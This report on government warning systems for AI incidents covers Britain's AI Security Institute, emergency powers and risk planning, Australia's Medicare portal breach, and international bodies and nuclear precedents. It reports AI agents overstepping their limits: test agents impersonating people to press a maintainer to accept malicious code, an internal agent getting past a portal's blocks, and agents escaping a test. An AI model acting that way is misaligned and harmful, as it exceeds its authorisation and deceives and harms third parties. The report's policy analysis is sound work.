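In September 2026 AISI lost some of its access to new American models. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to selected partners on 1 September but did not give it to the institute. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that no organisation outside the United States had received the model, and that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release (ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*). Later that month the White House asked both companies to keep their newest models from AISI until American officials had tested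 them. A US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. AISI's early access to Astra is hard to reconcile with that policy, unless American testers had already finished with the model.

The Trump administration dropped the request in October, after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. AISI then began testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When a reporter asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). Britain could lose its earliest warnings again if the US government reversed its decision.

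### Unsanctioned actions in the institute's own tests

One of AISI's most serious warnings came from a test that went wrong. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, describes how AI agents it was testing acted against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. Staff had run a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. To measure the models' full capabilities, they had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

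In 10 of the runs, an agent went beyond the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

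Mythos 5 therefore misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, or about 3%. These figures are a poor guide to how often the models would do this elsewhere. One agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind, so the runs were not independent. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the agent believe it could solve the task only by going outside the exercise.

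AISI's security team received an alert on the morning of 28 July and ended every run within an hour. The institute needed no one else's permission because the tests were its own. But the activity had started three days earlier. Staff noticed it through general security monitoring because they had no system for watching the tests as they ran. AISI admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered soon enough as models improved.

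AISI then told GitHub, which hosted the software project, and contacted the other people affected. If the same agents had been running on a company's servers, AISI could have warned the company but could not have ended the runs.

### Emergency powers

If AISI confirmed the pathogen flaw from the opening example in a model that runs on American servers, and the developer refused to withdraw the model, ministers' broadest power would be to make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. The Act allows this when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or when war or terrorism threatens serious damage to the country's security.

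The Act also covers an emergency that is "about to occur", so ministers might be able to use it before anyone has been hurt, which the American bill would not allow. They must show that the need is urgent and that existing law is too weak or too slow. The regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can. They lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, but ministers can make new ones.

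Under such regulations, ministers could probably order data centres in Britain to stop running a model, or British internet companies to block it. An order to a developer with no staff or servers in the country would be hard to enforce. Lawyers could also dispute whether a flaw nobody has yet misused counts as an emergency about to occur. Ministers did not use these powers even for COVID-19, when Parliament passed a separate law instead. The government has asked for views ahead of a review of the Act, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026).

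### The October measures and the cyber bill

In a speech in London on 12 October, Narayan announced several measures, including a plan for him and two other ministers to lead the use of frontier AI to find weaknesses in government computer systems. A monitoring service had already helped cut the time officials took to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Finding and fixing weaknesses makes public services harder to attack whichever model the attacker uses, and it needs no cooperation from foreign developers.

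AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre, which helps defend British networks, would also work out how to contain incidents involving AI agents. The government would consider stronger legal protections and ways to report near misses. Narayan told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system" (Tech.eu), but no law let him enforce this. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, said the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced*).

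A week later the government proposed an amendment on AI incidents to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was then in the House of Lords. The bill updates rules from 2018 that require essential services such as hospitals and energy companies to protect their computer systems. It extends those rules to data centres and more IT suppliers, and lets ministers give directions to regulated companies when national security requires it. An AI developer is not subject to these rules merely because a British hospital uses its model.

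According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help the government learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, and later regulations and consultation will settle the details. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes it as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

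*Cyber security*, an opinion piece Miller wrote after MPs debated the bill in late November, describes a narrower power. By Miller's account, the government could gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident. Companies would report near misses voluntarily, if at all. Miller objects that a company that never supervised its agents has no oversight to lose. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her. If even the bill's sponsor finds it hard to give an example, the clause is likely to cause arguments in an emergency about whether it applies.

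By these accounts, the clause mainly helps the government investigate an incident after it happens, which would still be useful. OpenAI took a week to connect its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion. If the victim had been a British hospital, a British authority that could demand records might have pressed the company sooner. But the pathogen flaw would probably not count as an incident until someone misused it.

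| Source of authority | What the government can do | Reach over a model run from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's arrangements with developers | Test a model and advise the company | Yes, while the company and its government agree |
| Civil Contingencies Act | Give orders in an emergency | Mainly by blocking access from Britain |
| Cyber bill's rules for essential services | Make British operators protect their systems and report incidents | Only over how those operators use it |
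| Cyber bill's clause on AI incidents | Gather information, and perhaps inspect and test | Yes on paper, but hard to enforce against a company with no British presence |

A British block, like a withdrawal from the European market, would leave the model available everywhere else. Asked whether British safeguards were futile without closer alignment with the United States, Narayan said the government would go further than its allies where it needed to (LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences 'likely, if not inevitable', minister warns*). But ministers would still have to persuade the developer or the US government to shut down a model on American servers.

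### What the national risk assessment leaves out

The UK government assigns each major risk to a lead department, which plans for it and directs the response. In the largest crises, the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work, takes a leading role. Ministers told Parliament in June that they had written this role into their crisis manual, the Amber Book, to make each department's responsibilities clear (Parallel Parliament (2026)). The Cabinet Office has also drawn up an internal plan for each catastrophic risk, with indicative thresholds for taking charge, according to the UK Government's update on its response to the COVID-19 inquiry.

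It is unclear whether any of those plans covers an out-of-control AI system. The government ranks its risks in a classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a version as the National Risk Register. The register covers acute risks, sudden events such as floods and terrorist attacks. Officials class AI as a "chronic" risk, a slow pressure like climate change, and assess it separately by another method. They also consider how AI could make acute events worse, for example by speeding up cyberattacks, but that does not require anyone to plan for an AI emergency as such.

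The assessment also has a time limit. Officials estimate the chance of an accident or natural disaster over the next five years, but look only two years ahead for malicious acts because those threats change faster, according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). An August 2026 paper on AI crisis planning by Mengesha and colleagues describes a two-year limit for all emerging risks, but this seems to reflect an older rule, because the Cabinet Office had already extended the period for non-malicious risks. A member of the Lords committee on risk planning criticised the older limit in a 2023 debate, saying the system was biased against unlikely but very damaging events (Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023)).

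The longer period may cover an agent that escapes by accident, but a terrorist's use of the pathogen flaw would fall under the two-year limit. Two years is a short time to recruit testers, pass a law and rehearse a response.

Mengesha and colleagues report that the assessment also leaves out risks with a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. Over five years, that is a probability of about

$$5 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} = 0.005\%$$

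Even an estimate of a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe in the next five years would be 20 times the limit. Choosing a number at all is therefore a bigger obstacle than the limit itself, because experts' forecasts about AI differ so widely.

Focusing on the top-ranked risk can leave planners unprepared for a similar one. Pandemic influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for people spreading COVID-19 without symptoms. The government now plans for five routes of transmission instead of basing its plans on influenza.

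In a second exercise, the National Capabilities Assessment, officials judge how well the government could respond. In 2026 they reviewed 23 capabilities against the worst cases they consider plausible. For the first time, a dedicated team challenged the results, with help from the Government Office for Science. The Cabinet Office says it is dealing with the weaknesses found, but the assessment is internal, so outsiders cannot tell how prepared the government is for an AI emergency. Mengesha and colleagues consider the assessment the only current way for Britain to prepare for such an emergency. They want it to include AI scenarios, but found that no body is responsible for working out what an AI crisis would require of government departments collectively.

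### How to list what a government must be able to do

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to produce that list without first predicting which crisis is most likely. They define a capability as a function applied to a target. For example, "containment × deployment" is the ability to cut off a model that people are using. Their full list has 65 such pairs.

They then build scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. Planners who simply pick scenarios tend to pick what already worries them. Twelve of the 15 scenarios behind an American list of emergency capabilities concerned terrorism, which skewed the list. Mengesha and colleagues instead choose three yes-or-no questions, or axes, for each class and look for a scenario for every combination of answers:

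$$2^3 = 8 \text{ scenarios per class}$$

For biological attacks, the axes are whether someone intends the harm, whether the user has authority to use the model for that purpose, and whether access is concentrated or widespread. The pathogen flaw involves intended harm by an unauthorised user of a widely available model. If several scenarios fit one combination, the team prefers the more severe. Another team might choose different axes, but readers can see this team's choice.

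Raters judge each capability in each scenario. They first answer three yes-or-no questions, which the paper calls gates:

- Applicable: does the scenario create a need for the capability?
- Deployable: could a competent government improvise it in time, without special preparation?
- Necessary: would the response fail without it?

They then score its effectiveness (E) and its harmful side effects (X) from 1 to 3. A side-effect score of 1 means that the action requires only money and effort, while a 3 means that it causes lasting harm or harms people who faced little of the original danger. Each scenario also has a severity (S), from 1 for a national crisis to 3 for a threat to humanity's existence.

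A government can then apply whichever decision rule matches its priorities. To take invented scores, suppose that cutting off the model with the pathogen flaw is applicable and necessary, with E = 3, X = 2 because legitimate users lose access, and S = 2:

| Decision rule | Condition | Does the shutdown pass? |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Applicable, E at least 2, X at most 2 | Yes |
| Decisive-only | E = 3, X at most 2 | Yes |
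| Do-no-harm | E at least 2, X = 1 | No |
| Load-bearing | Necessary, E at least 2 | Yes |
| Worst-case | Necessary, E at least 2, S = 3 | No |

A capability's score under each rule is the share of scenarios in which it passes. None of the rules uses the "deployable" answer, which instead identifies the capabilities a government must build before a crisis.

### What the pilot found

The team has tried the method on 13 of the 65 capabilities, with at most two people rating each. The raters judged that governments would need to prepare 12 of the 13 in advance. The shortfall was largest for loss of control, where 62% of capability-scenario pairings involved something a government would need but could not improvise. The figure was 57% for concentration of power, 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks. Existing health and security agencies could do more of the work in responding to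 the last two.

Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. To see why that matters, suppose that a government has a 90% chance of carrying out each one and that the chances are independent. Its chance of carrying out all 12 would be

$$0.9^{12} \approx 0.28$$

or 28%. The 90% is invented, but if the pilot is right, a government that is good at most of the tasks could still fail overall.

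Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules. The paper suggests that a government could start on both before agreeing on how much risk to accept. The agreement between rules is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because most of them require effectiveness of at least 2 and so were likely to produce similar rankings. When the team counted only decisive actions, mobilising institutions passed in 4% of scenarios, while cutting off deployed models passed in 32%, more than any other capability.

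The pilot provides only weak evidence. The researchers rated the capabilities themselves and describe the numbers as illustrative. Most governments have never tried these actions, so the raters had to guess how well they would work. They also assumed a generally competent government and did not measure the capabilities of Britain or any other country. Results from a fuller version would need similarly cautious interpretation, since pandemic preparedness scores poorly predicted how individual countries performed.

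The finding that most capabilities need to be prepared in advance is easier to accept than the rankings, because a government can rarely recruit testers or obtain new legal powers during a crisis that lasts a few days.

### Where the response plans agree

Mengesha and colleagues criticise earlier work for examining one kind of danger in depth and ignoring the rest. One of their examples is *The Case for AI Loss of Control Response Planning* (October 2025), in which Boudreaux, Vermeer and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, outline a plan for responding to AI systems that escape human control. Another is *Preparing for AI Security Incidents* (September 2025), in which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, concentrates on emergency powers for the British government, such as the power to restrict public access to a model or make companies share information.

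The criticism is unfair to their third example, Wasil and colleagues' 2024 study of the US government, which covered loss of control, the theft of a powerful model by a foreign state, and users bypassing a model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. Its account of American institutions is now mostly out of date because it predates California's SB 53 and the June shutdown order, but its proposals for a hotline and regular drills are still relevant.

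Though they differ in scope, the four works agree that a government should be able to detect a dangerous incident, get reliable information from the developer, know which office is in charge, and contain the system. They agree partly because Mengesha and colleagues took some of their functions from the other three. The works differ more in emphasis, as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience starts from missing legal powers, while the pilot mostly ranks coordination above containment.

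Mengesha and colleagues recommend two inexpensive first steps: naming a lead institution for each kind of AI crisis, and checking which developers, suppliers and foreign regulators officials could reach during one. Britain already has ways to practise both. The Cabinet Office has trained more than 4,500 civil servants in crisis management since 2023, and its latest pandemic exercise, the largest in British history, brought together national departments, the devolved governments and local emergency planners over three main days. A similar exercise built around the pathogen flaw would show how long it takes to reach an American developer, and what ministers could do if it refused to help.

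## Warnings that cross borders: Australia's Medicare portal and the international bodies

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the company took about 12 weeks to tell the government. Australia depended on an American developer for the warning, and no international body had the job of passing on the news sooner.

### From the breach to the prime minister

On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get non-public data from a government health institute, it turned to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It got past the portal's blocks and opened public and non-public files. OpenAI later reported no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, and ministers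 called the impact minor.

Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages that the government gave parliament in November.

| Date in 2026 | Who knew | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | Nobody | The agent opens files on the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team | It records the breach while reviewing old test and training runs |
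| 10 September | OpenAI | It emails a public inbox for security tips |
| 11 September | Cybersecurity staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare | They find the email almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency's executives and the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency | Staff confirm the flaw and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute | Ministers' offices pass on the news |
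| 24 September | The public | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach |

Services Australia could switch off its own portal without asking anyone, and it did so on the day its staff confirmed the flaw. It was slower to tell the rest of the government. Staff had marked the breach as low impact, and when a minister's aide asked on 19 September whether the AI Safety Institute was involved, the aide was told it was not.

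The delay did little damage because the agent had finished in June, but an attacker might have used the same weakness. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke later said that the time between someone detecting a software flaw and someone exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. By that estimate, an attacker who found the flaw when OpenAI sent its email could have used it before anyone at Services Australia read the message.

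### What Australian law let the government do

OpenAI had no clear legal duty to report the breach. Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act requires the operators of important systems to report serious cyber incidents, in the worst cases within 12 hours, and lets the government direct those operators in an emergency. These duties fall on the organisation under attack, not on a foreign company whose software carried out the attack. Privacy law requires organisations to report certain leaks of personal information, but the agent does not seem to have taken any.

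The government therefore had to ask for cooperation. On 17 September the Signals Directorate helped arrange a call with OpenAI's security team in San Francisco for 22 September, though Services Australia spoke to the company before then. The agency's security chief also planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without consulting the government first. Ministers' staff were following news reports to work out whether the company would announce the breach before they did.

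Criminal law offered little more. The Australian Federal Police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. According to the same article, the agent broke no current law, but no court has considered the question. The main federal offence of unauthorised access requires a person to intend the access and know it is unauthorised. OpenAI says it did not intend the breach, so prosecutors would face the same difficulty as in the Hugging Face case.

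### What the October hearing established

On 6 October a parliamentary committee on AI questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, in Sydney. He apologised and said the company had delayed between August and September because it wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone, but had since learned that it was better to share partial information. OpenAI's staff had contacted Services Australia's technical team instead of ministers because they saw the breach as a technical matter, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*.

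Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. In September, ministers had said that the agent's contacts with three other government websites seemed normal (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government sites. The company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about similar incidents. It was spending over US$500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records for more with AI models (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). No government could have carried out that search, because only OpenAI had the records.

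Anthropic told the committee that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of an Australian government site. The committee had no obvious way to check this. Kwon said OpenAI now monitored its training runs in real time, which had let it warn the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI* reports that both companies welcomed the idea of compulsory reporting and acknowledged that disclosure was currently voluntary.

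### What has changed since

On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by government agencies. He promised a regulator that could evaluate models independently and impose large penalties. The government plans to introduce an AI bill in 2027, and officials are considering a new offence of failing to prevent an AI system from causing harm. Companies that report promptly could receive some protection from penalties.

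Some headlines said that Australia would require companies to report incidents, but the recommendation is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" (Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026)). The government did not publish the review's findings, so outsiders cannot tell what the reviewers thought had gone wrong inside Services Australia. It also had not said what the reporting deadline would be. National standards due by the end of the year should explain how to report incidents.

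Under a deadline of 72 hours from discovery, like New York's, OpenAI's warning would have come by 15 August, 26 days sooner but still eight weeks after the breach. To shorten that delay further, a law would have to make developers monitor their agents as they run. An Australian regulator could fine OpenAI, which has staff and customers in the country, more easily than it could stop a training run in the United States.

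### What the international bodies may do

Information Age's account of the first nine days after OpenAI's email mentions no international body. Several such bodies now deal with AI risk, but none could have required OpenAI or the US government to warn Australia.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 over American objections. The members serve as individuals and publish a yearly summary of the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The summary may inform policy but may not prescribe it, and military AI is outside the panel's remit. The panel can warn governments that a danger is growing, but a yearly report is of little use to them right after an agent has broken into a portal.

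The *International AI Safety Report* is a separate project that grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, chairs it. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers for the 2026 edition, but these advisers gave only technical feedback. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) does not endorse any particular policy, and neither Bengio nor his advisers can open an investigation.

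The network of government AI institutes has more practical expertise. Australia, Britain, the United States, the EU and six other founding members, not including China, set it up in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members compare testing methods and run joint tests. They can also share warnings through the network if they choose to, but cooperation between them is fragile. The White House, for example, asked American developers to withhold new models from Britain's institute.

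The newest arrangement is between the United States and China, which host most of the leading AI developers. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for the two countries to discuss AI incidents, along with a wider dialogue on advanced AI, Axios reported. Officials in each country could use the channel to warn the other quickly. It was unclear from the announcement which incidents, if any, either government would have to report. The channel would help a third country like Australia only if one of the two governments chose to contact it.

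| Body | Mandate | Means | Issue a warning? | Receive one? | Act on one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Summarise evidence each year | 40 part-time experts | Yes, in general terms | No formal route | No |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Summarise research, without policy advice | A chair, expert writers and government-nominated advisers | Yes, in general terms | No formal route | No |
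| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Compare methods and test jointly | Staff of the national institutes | Yes, if members agree | Informally, through members | Only through members' own national powers |
| US–China channel | Let the two governments discuss incidents | Officials on each side | Yes, to each other | Yes, from each other | Only under each country's own law |

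Cybersecurity has an older system, in which national computer emergency response teams share technical warnings through regional and global networks. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* counts membership in these networks as one sign that a country can exchange information about AI risks. The teams could have handled the Medicare warning, which concerned an ordinary software flaw. They would be less useful for the pathogen flaw from the opening example, because their work does not require biologists.

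### Deciding when an incident needs other countries

Even a well-staffed international body would have to decide which incidents deserved its attention. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight questions for deciding this. The answers lead to one of three results: escalation, which mobilises other countries; an alert, which sends them information or offers of support; or no international response.

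The team reviewed the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and rules from health, finance, nuclear safety and other fields. The third question is the team's most important departure from existing AI law, because it triggers escalation before anyone has confirmed harm. It applies when a model has given expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, when someone has stolen the weights of a dangerous model, or when a system has evaded its developer's control. SB 53 might not cover the pathogen flaw, but the flaw would probably qualify under the third question once the model had given a user such help.

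The table applies the questions to the Medicare breach. The middle column shows how the breach might look to an official who knew of no other incident, and the last column adds the Hugging Face intrusion and OpenAI's other cases. The paper came out before the breach, so the answers are an interpretation of the published criteria.

| Question | Medicare breach alone | With OpenAI's other incidents |
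|---|---|---|
| 1. Did AI help cause it? | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Is the system in scope? | Yes, as the criteria exempt no field | Yes |
| 3. Weapon help, stolen weights or loss of control? | Probably not | Arguably, because agents escaped a test at Hugging Face |
| 4. Is it part of a pattern? | None known | Yes, so assess the harm together |
| 5. Has it caused severe or catastrophic harm? | No | Probably not |
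| 6. Must countries cooperate to contain it or warn others? | No | Yes, because it affected organisations in several countries |
| 7. Has it caused permanent harm with effects abroad? | No | No need to ask |
| 8. Is it a near miss that others may face? | Yes | No need to ask |
| **Result** | **Alert** | **Escalation** |

The result therefore depends on who is answering. By September OpenAI knew about many of the incidents, while Services Australia had one email and news reports. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers can see most AI hazards first but have the least reason to report them. Developers also miss some hazards. In one case the team studied, a Russian network of more than 280 websites planted propaganda for AI models to learn from. Intelligence analysts and journalists uncovered the campaign, which no developer's monitoring had detected.

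To measure permanence for the seventh question, the paper uses a number, *D*, from 0 for damage that people can fully undo to 1 for damage they cannot undo at all. Assessors estimate it for four tasks in turn: stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring the technology and restoring society. If nobody can regain control, as when thieves have copied a model's weights, *D* is 1 for that task and for both tasks after it. Early on, assessors use the highest value that the evidence allows and lower it as they learn more. This makes them less likely to dismiss a serious incident in its first days but causes more false alarms.

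The team tried the questions on ten real incidents. Five led to escalation, two to alerts and three to no action. Ten cases are too few to show that the questions work, and the team accepts that other assessors might have answered differently. The team set aside a case about Israeli military targeting software as outside the scope, which seems to conflict with the rule that no field is exempt.

The paper also leaves open which institution should receive an escalated incident. In Australia's case, the authority that suffered the breach had no power over the developer, which the paper calls "enforcement mismatch". It concludes that the well-tested cross-border systems were not designed for AI, and that those designed for AI lack binding thresholds and procedures.

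### Preparing agreements before a crisis

In a 2026 paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues doubt that governments will build such a system in normal times. The United States can regulate its own companies and has little reason to accept outside limits. China is unwilling to let foreigners inspect its models' weights and training. Wilkinson and colleagues expect rapid progress only after a crisis makes inaction untenable, and they want governments to prepare for that moment.

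They recommend drafting agreements in advance, with sections that governments can adapt to each crisis. They cite as a precedent the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which cut the use of certain refrigerant gases. American officials had a full draft years before there was enough political support to adopt it. Governments would also agree on "red lines", such as AI help with biological weapons, and on triggers that activate emergency powers at home. Courts and legislatures would oversee those powers. Officials would also have hotlines to use alongside the slower formal meetings.

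For the technical work, Wilkinson and colleagues want rapid-response teams that can cross borders, like those used in disease outbreaks. They think the institutes' network is the most realistic place to base these teams, starting with countries that already trust each other. The institutes would need formal duties in a crisis and the money to carry them out. The White House's request about the British institute suggests that even close allies would first need a firm promise of access.

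Their historical evidence is mixed. They argue that the 2007–08 financial crisis led to real reform because it hurt all the major powers, institutions already existed to carry out changes, and people broadly agreed on what had gone wrong. COVID-19 was a larger crisis, yet governments argued over its origins and the experts' advice. These two cases and their third, a 2017 cyberattack, are too few to establish which crises lead to reform. The strategy also offers little protection from the first disaster, which might be an epidemic.

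Governments can act on a risk before it causes a disaster. The Option Space, a blog, includes the discovery of the ozone hole among "warning shots", events that make an extreme future risk feel real to policymakers and the public. In 1987, before most people had felt any harm, countries agreed to phase out the chemicals responsible. But scientists could measure the hole and companies were developing substitutes, and neither advantage has a close equivalent in AI.

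### The two nuclear conventions of 1986

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government said nothing publicly until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted two conventions at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), one on notification and one on assistance.

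Under the notification convention, a state must immediately tell other countries about an accident if radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and could threaten their safety. This duty begins before anyone abroad has come to harm. The state can contact the other countries directly or through the IAEA. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident and send updates as it learns more. States can choose whether to report accidents involving nuclear weapons, which made the convention easier for military powers to accept.

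Under the assistance convention, a state can ask other members or the IAEA for experts and equipment, even if the accident happened elsewhere. Members that are asked must quickly say whether they can help, but they do not have to help. The country that asks normally directs the work on its own territory. Brazil requested help in 1987, after scavengers in the city of Goiânia broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine.

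Two similar agreements for AI would have addressed different parts of Australia's problem. The first would have required the US government to warn Australia once it knew that an American company's agent had entered an Australian system. The second would have allowed Australia to ask for the agent's records and for specialists who understood the model. A poorer country with no equivalent of the Signals Directorate would need the second agreement even more.

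The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the Soviet state ran the reactor at Chernobyl, while private companies run most advanced AI models, so a government might have nothing to report unless its own law required developers to notify it first. Second, instruments in Sweden revealed the Chernobyl accident by detecting its radiation. Australia had no such independent evidence in June, and a government that wanted to conceal an AI incident might well succeed. An AI notification agreement would therefore work best alongside national reporting laws and better monitoring of the systems that agents attack.

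### Objections to a new international body

The countries that host the leading developers are unlikely to let an international body give those companies orders. The United States has left WHO and objected to the UN panel, which can only write reports. Wilkinson and colleagues add that the UN lacks the speed and technical skill to keep up with AI, and that deciding by consensus tends to weaken its agreements. A body without the United States and China would have no authority over most of the models that raised concern.

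This is a good argument against an international regulator but a much weaker one against a duty to notify. The Soviet Union and the United States both signed the 1986 conventions during the Cold War, and neither had to let a foreign official run its reactors. Countries that host developers can be victims too, since OpenAI's agents also affected US government departments. The United States and China have already agreed to discuss incidents with each other, so extending warnings to other affected countries would be a smaller step than accepting an inspector.

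Australia could require any company that sells AI services there to report incidents affecting Australian systems, and could share those reports with governments that have similar laws. The EU can already go further and take a model off its market. Such measures would give smaller countries some influence over foreign developers, though a company could leave a small market if compliance cost too much.

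A second objection is that people learn to ignore alarms from a body with no powers. Many governments delayed for a month after WHO issued its highest alert in January 2020, and an AI body might issue alerts more often, about dangers that are harder to see. If it warned about every agent that strayed outside a test, officials would soon stop reading its warnings.

Separating alerts from escalations would help, because most incidents would produce only a technical notice and governments could reserve escalations for a few. Wilkinson and colleagues propose triggers that would also tie each escalation to a prepared action, though governments would still have to pass the necessary laws. A warning can be useful without any international power behind it when the recipient controls what is at risk. OpenAI could not order Services Australia to act, but the agency took the portal offline five days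 after OpenAI's email. It would probably have acted sooner if the email had gone to an office staffed around the clock.

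## What the cases share, and how to design a warning system around its recipients

Services Australia could take the Medicare portal offline because it owned the portal. Most recipients in the eight cases either had less control over the danger or did not use the control they had.

| Case | Who warned | Who received the warning | Mandate | Capacity | Lead time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
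| Rwanda, 1994 | General Dallaire | UN peacekeeping headquarters | Narrow, and officials read it narrowly | About 2,500 ill-equipped troops | 85 days | No raid; some 800,000 people died |
| UK banks, 2004–07 | The Bank of England and joint exercises | Treasury | No law for failing banks | One small team | About three years | A bank run, then an emergency law |
| COVID-19, 2020 | WHO | National governments | Broad at home | Ready in South Korea, poor testing in the US | Weeks | Most governments delayed |
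| AI reporting laws, 2026 | Developers, and an expert panel in the EU | EU AI Office; California's emergency office | EU: test and withdraw; California: receive reports | EU: unclear; California: no testers | Not yet known | No public alert or report by mid-November |
| Anthropic's models, June 2026 | Amazon | US Commerce Department | Export controls, on doubtful legal grounds | A testing office of about 30 people | Unknown | Offline in about a day; order lifted after 18 days |
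| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI's monitoring tool | OpenAI's on-call staff | Full control of the test | Enough to stop it | 14 days | Testing continued and agents broke in |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Its own security monitoring | Its own staff | Full control of its tests | Over 100 technical staff | None; the activity was three days old | Runs ended within an hour |
| Medicare portal, 2026 | OpenAI | Services Australia | Full control of the portal, none over OpenAI | An inbox that staff checked late | None; the breach was 12 weeks old | Portal offline in five days |

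The UN's peacekeeping officials and the British Treasury each lacked a power that someone else could have granted, and both failed to ask for it in time. The UN officials never told the Security Council about Dallaire's cable, and the Treasury put off legislation on failing banks.

Recipients that controlled whatever was at risk already had the authority to act, so new legal powers would have done little to help them. OpenAI's staff misjudged an alert, Services Australia found an email late, and nobody at the British institute was watching the tests as they ran.

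The cases differ too much to show whether mandate, capacity or political will matters most. The harm ranges from genocide to a minor breach of a statistics website. Some dangers also change in response to the warning. Rwandan party leaders reportedly handed out weapons faster once they knew of the informant's claims, and savers queued outside Northern Rock after hearing of its rescue, but a virus does not react to a WHO emergency declaration. None of the AI cases has involved mass casualties, so they are a poor guide to how governments would behave if thousands of lives were at stake. The comparison also leaves out warnings that worked so well that no inquiry followed.

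### Somalia in 2011

Forecasters warned of famine in Somalia for 11 months before the United Nations declared one on 20 July 2011. *Famine Early Warning and Early Action* (Bailey, 2012) counts 78 bulletins and more than 50 briefings from the two main forecasting bodies, one of them the US-funded Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET). In March 2011, FEWS NET predicted "localised famine conditions" in the south if its worst-case assumptions came true, according to ENN, a network of nutrition specialists.

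Funding stayed almost flat until the declaration of famine on 20 July 2011. Donors had given $309 million by then and $625 million a month later. *The 2011 Famine in Somalia* (Seal and Bailey, 2013) reports that the famine killed about 258,000 people.

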